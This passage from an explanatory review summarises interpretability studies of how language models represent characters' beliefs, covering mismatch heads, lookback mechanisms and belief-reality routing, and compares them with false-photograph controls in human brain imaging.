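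Mostly the same attention heads responded to the mismatch in all three tasks. The heads' scores on the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their scores on the code task and at 0.76 with their scores on the photograph task. But most heads had little effect in any task, so a few strong ones could account for much of these correlations.

A second experiment tested the overlap more directly. Sahin and colleagues measured the average difference in the output of 22 mismatch heads between up-to-date and out-of-date prompts. They then added this difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference from photograph prompts shifted the answers by 23.2 on the scale above, compared with 20.9 for belief prompts and 15.6 for code prompts, all relative to random changes of the same size. The photograph prompts did at least as well as the belief prompts, even though the belief difference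 came from the same prompts used in the test.

The signals were less interchangeable on the other tasks. On photograph prompts, the belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect, and the code signal had 23%. On code prompts, the belief signal had 36% of the code signal's effect, and the photograph signal had 39%.

In all the stories, the outdated answer was also the first place mentioned, so these heads might just have been applying the first-place rule. Sahin and colleagues checked this with Python programs, which can put the queried value anywhere. The outputs of the heads they had selected with belief stories matched the difference between a copy and a second name (0.78) much better than any measure of the value's position (0.30 at most). Those heads still shifted the answer when the correct value was at the same point in both programs.

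The link to the later heads is weaker. When the researchers removed the mismatch signal from false-belief stories, the later heads gave more weight to the truck's new location than to its old one. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had the opposite effect. But the model changed its answer to the other location in only 5% of the false-belief stories and 31% of the true-belief ones. The average shift in the false-belief stories was very large, at 13.5 on the scale above, so the model must have been extremely confident in its original answers for so few to change.

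### The photograph control in brain imaging

Psychologists designed the false-photograph task for children, and neuroscientists adopted it to find out which brain regions deal specifically with beliefs. False-photograph and false-belief stories both require a reader to remember how things were before they changed, so any extra activity during the belief stories should come from thinking about a mind.

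*Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) combined eight years of such scans from 462 neurotypical adults. In one belief story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and puts them under the bed. In one "photograph" story, the artist Sargent paints a river bank that a dam later floods, and the reader has to say whether the bank in the painting is wooded. Belief stories produce more activity than photograph stories in a consistent set of regions, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

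The contrast between beliefs and photographs doesn't measure how well someone understands other minds. Dufour and colleagues found no difference in these regions between neurotypical adults and 31 autistic adults, although the autistic participants had difficulty with theory of mind in a moral-judgement task. Some of the regions may also respond to people in general. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites a study in which the medial prefrontal cortex was as active for stories about a person's appearance as for stories about their thoughts.

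Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, object that an old photograph of an ice-cream van is not false, because it correctly shows where the van was and does not represent where it is now. A closer match to a false belief would be a signpost that still points to the lake after the van has gone to the town hall. In two earlier imaging studies that used such signs, a region on the right side of the brain responded to them no more than to photographs, and less than to false beliefs. The corresponding region on the left, and the precuneus, responded to signs as strongly as to beliefs. People therefore seem to use some of the same brain regions for misleading signs and false beliefs, while the region on the right is more selective for beliefs.

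This objection also applies to Sahin and colleagues' experiment. Their photographs and copied lists are out of date, not false, and every one of their belief stories involves a change that someone may have missed. The heads may therefore respond to the presence of an old value alongside a new one, rather than to a misrepresentation of the present. Stories about mislabelled containers could distinguish these possibilities, because a person who trusts the label is wrong from the start, without anything changing.

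### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model connects a belief with the person who holds it. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains. If the question is about a container that Bob couldn't see being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

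They found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. The model attaches one copy of a label to the information it may need later and carries another copy forward to the question. Matching the two copies retrieves the information. For Bob's bottle, the steps are:

1. The model labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink.
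2. It stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle with the word "beer".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their labels also reach the end of the prompt. Matching them with the stored copies retrieves the label "first drink".
4. A second match uses that label to retrieve the word "beer".

The best evidence comes from an experiment with two stories. In the first, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The second has different drinks, and the right answer is tea, its first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this in the late layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", so these activations carried the word itself. When they did it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer for the first story and doesn't appear in the second.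 In those layers, the activations evidently represented something like "the first drink".

Another lookback takes account of who can see whom. Some stories state that Bob can observe Carla's actions. When the researchers copied activations from such a story into one where he couldn't observe her, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

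The experiment makes belief tracking unusually easy. The instructions state that people form beliefs only about what they do or observe, and the story states explicitly who can observe whom. Each container is filled only once, so Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it, and no one holds a false belief. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to the BigToM dataset. They also found it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

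### The colour Anna believes and the real one

A model also has to keep a false belief apart from the truth. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, put both into one prompt: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The prompt ended with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They varied the order of the first two sentences, so a model that always named the colour mentioned last would fail half the time.

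They searched for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer, and found two at different points in the prompt. The first is at the colour word. Directions trained to change the colour in Anna's belief also changed the real colour, and this effect was 87% to 95% as large in the three main models. This "slot" therefore stores colours whether or not they belong to a belief.

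The second set, at the question, acts as a "router" that selects which colour the model reports. The researchers copied the router's activations from a prompt about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. Every time, the model switched to the believed colour in its own prompt, not the colour in the other prompt. When they removed the belief router's directions from OLMo 2, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

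One of their control experiments shows why researchers intervene on activations instead of only reading them. A simple program could use the activations at a colour word to tell with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot that controlled the answer didn't distinguish between the two.

In other prompts, the model had to infer Carol's belief from a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Swapping the painter whom Carol sees changed the answer in 99% of cases for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The directions that control a stated belief also largely control an inferred one, so the model seems to store both kinds of belief in the same slot.

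Steele, Wen and Han (2026) extended the comparison to paintings, films, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations in a companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They trained directions to control the model's answer in one kind of context and applied them to others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the transferred directions averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models. Painting was the least typical context, because its directions worked less well elsewhere, while belief did not stand out from the rest.

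These models had only about 3 billion parameters. In the belief study, the same researchers found that a Qwen model of that size could not reliably distinguish a belief from the truth, so these results are weaker evidence about how a capable model does it.

In the companion study, Steele and colleagues gave a Qwen model an object's colour and a rule for sorting objects between two people. Changing one set of internal directions always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object, which a different set controlled. A model can evidently report a fact through one route and use it through another. The separation was less clean in a second model, and the test didn't involve a mistaken character, so this is only a possible explanation for the gap between stating a belief and acting on it in results like those on SimpleToM.

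### Beliefs and implied meanings

A model with a general way of representing minds should use it for more than false-belief stories. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, studied pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tests at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than general language tests did.

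The researchers then borrowed a method from brain imaging. They gave 20 models stories that require theory of mind and control stories that don't, including false-photograph stories. They identified the individual numbers in the models' layers that differed most between the two kinds of story, never more than 1% of the total, and set them to zero. Accuracy fell on tests of theory of mind and pragmatics but did not clearly fall on general language tests.

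The evidence that these numbers are specifically social is weak, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call their results "suggestive". Setting an equal quantity of control numbers to zero also lowered accuracy. Going by the estimates from their statistical model, about three-quarters of the fall happened with the control numbers too:

(0.25 − 0.06) / 0.25 ≈ 0.76 for theory of mind, and (0.30 − 0.07) / 0.30 ≈ 0.77 for pragmatics.

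Removing the numbers found using stories about irony and deceit, which should matter most for pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Removing the others often also damaged entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text. Theory of mind and pragmatics may therefore overlap partly because both depend on following the story.

### Does a general mechanism count as inferring beliefs?

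Sahin, Prakash, Steele and their colleagues agree that models separate the content of a belief from the signal that selects which content to report. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal selects either the old or the current place, and that a lookback then retrieves it. Steele and colleagues think their router may be part of the same process, but they haven't tested this. All three teams used a version of Qwen2.5-14B, so a direct comparison should be possible. None found a component that handles only beliefs.

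Memorised answers alone can't easily explain why a model would output "beer" when neither story called for it, or use the same heads for Alice's belief and a Python list. Sahin and colleagues accept that the model could still be using a very abstract template, such as "whatever missed the update keeps the old value", which is close to the rule that gives the right answer in all eight versions of Kosinski's cat story.

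One view is that this is enough to count as inferring a belief. Theory of mind is an ability, and its definition doesn't require a part of the brain or model dedicated to it. The model represents whether Alice's information is out of date based on what she saw, and changing that representation shifts the answer. People also rely on general abilities such as memory to follow these stories, and some of the brain regions they use respond as strongly to misleading signs as to mistaken people.

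The opposing view is that a belief is more than an outdated record. Alice can doubt what she believes, revise it when someone phones her, and combine it with what she wants, while a photograph can do none of this. If a model answers correctly about Alice and about a photograph for the same reason, its success may have nothing to do with understanding minds. Bloom and German used the photograph task to make a similar point about children's failures. In people, one ability can exist without the other, since older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the belief task. None of these studies identified a change to a model that ruins its answers about beliefs but not those about photographs. As Sahin and colleagues point out, though, failing to find a belief-specific mechanism doesn't prove that there isn't one.

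The first view is more convincing for the stories in these experiments, where a character's belief usually depends only on what she saw or missed. The experiments hardly test for a broader concept of belief, so it doesn't follow that the models have one. Sahin and colleagues used three story patterns, each with two possible answers and a single change. They did not study nested beliefs or a character who is later told something false.

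Apart from Prakash and colleagues' two large Llama models, the detailed evidence comes from models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, none of them near the frontier of 2026. The models also answered without first reasoning in writing. A reasoning model can write down who saw what and refer back to its notes, so it may rely less on the internal signals these studies found.

Sahin and colleagues have yet to test the mismatch heads on more varied stories, such as those ExploreToM generates. Ullman's glass containers would also be a useful test. If the heads still signalled a mismatch when John could see the cat through the glass, the error would be in how the model works out what he knows. If they didn't, and the model still named the cat's old location, the error would come later, when the model retrieves the answer.
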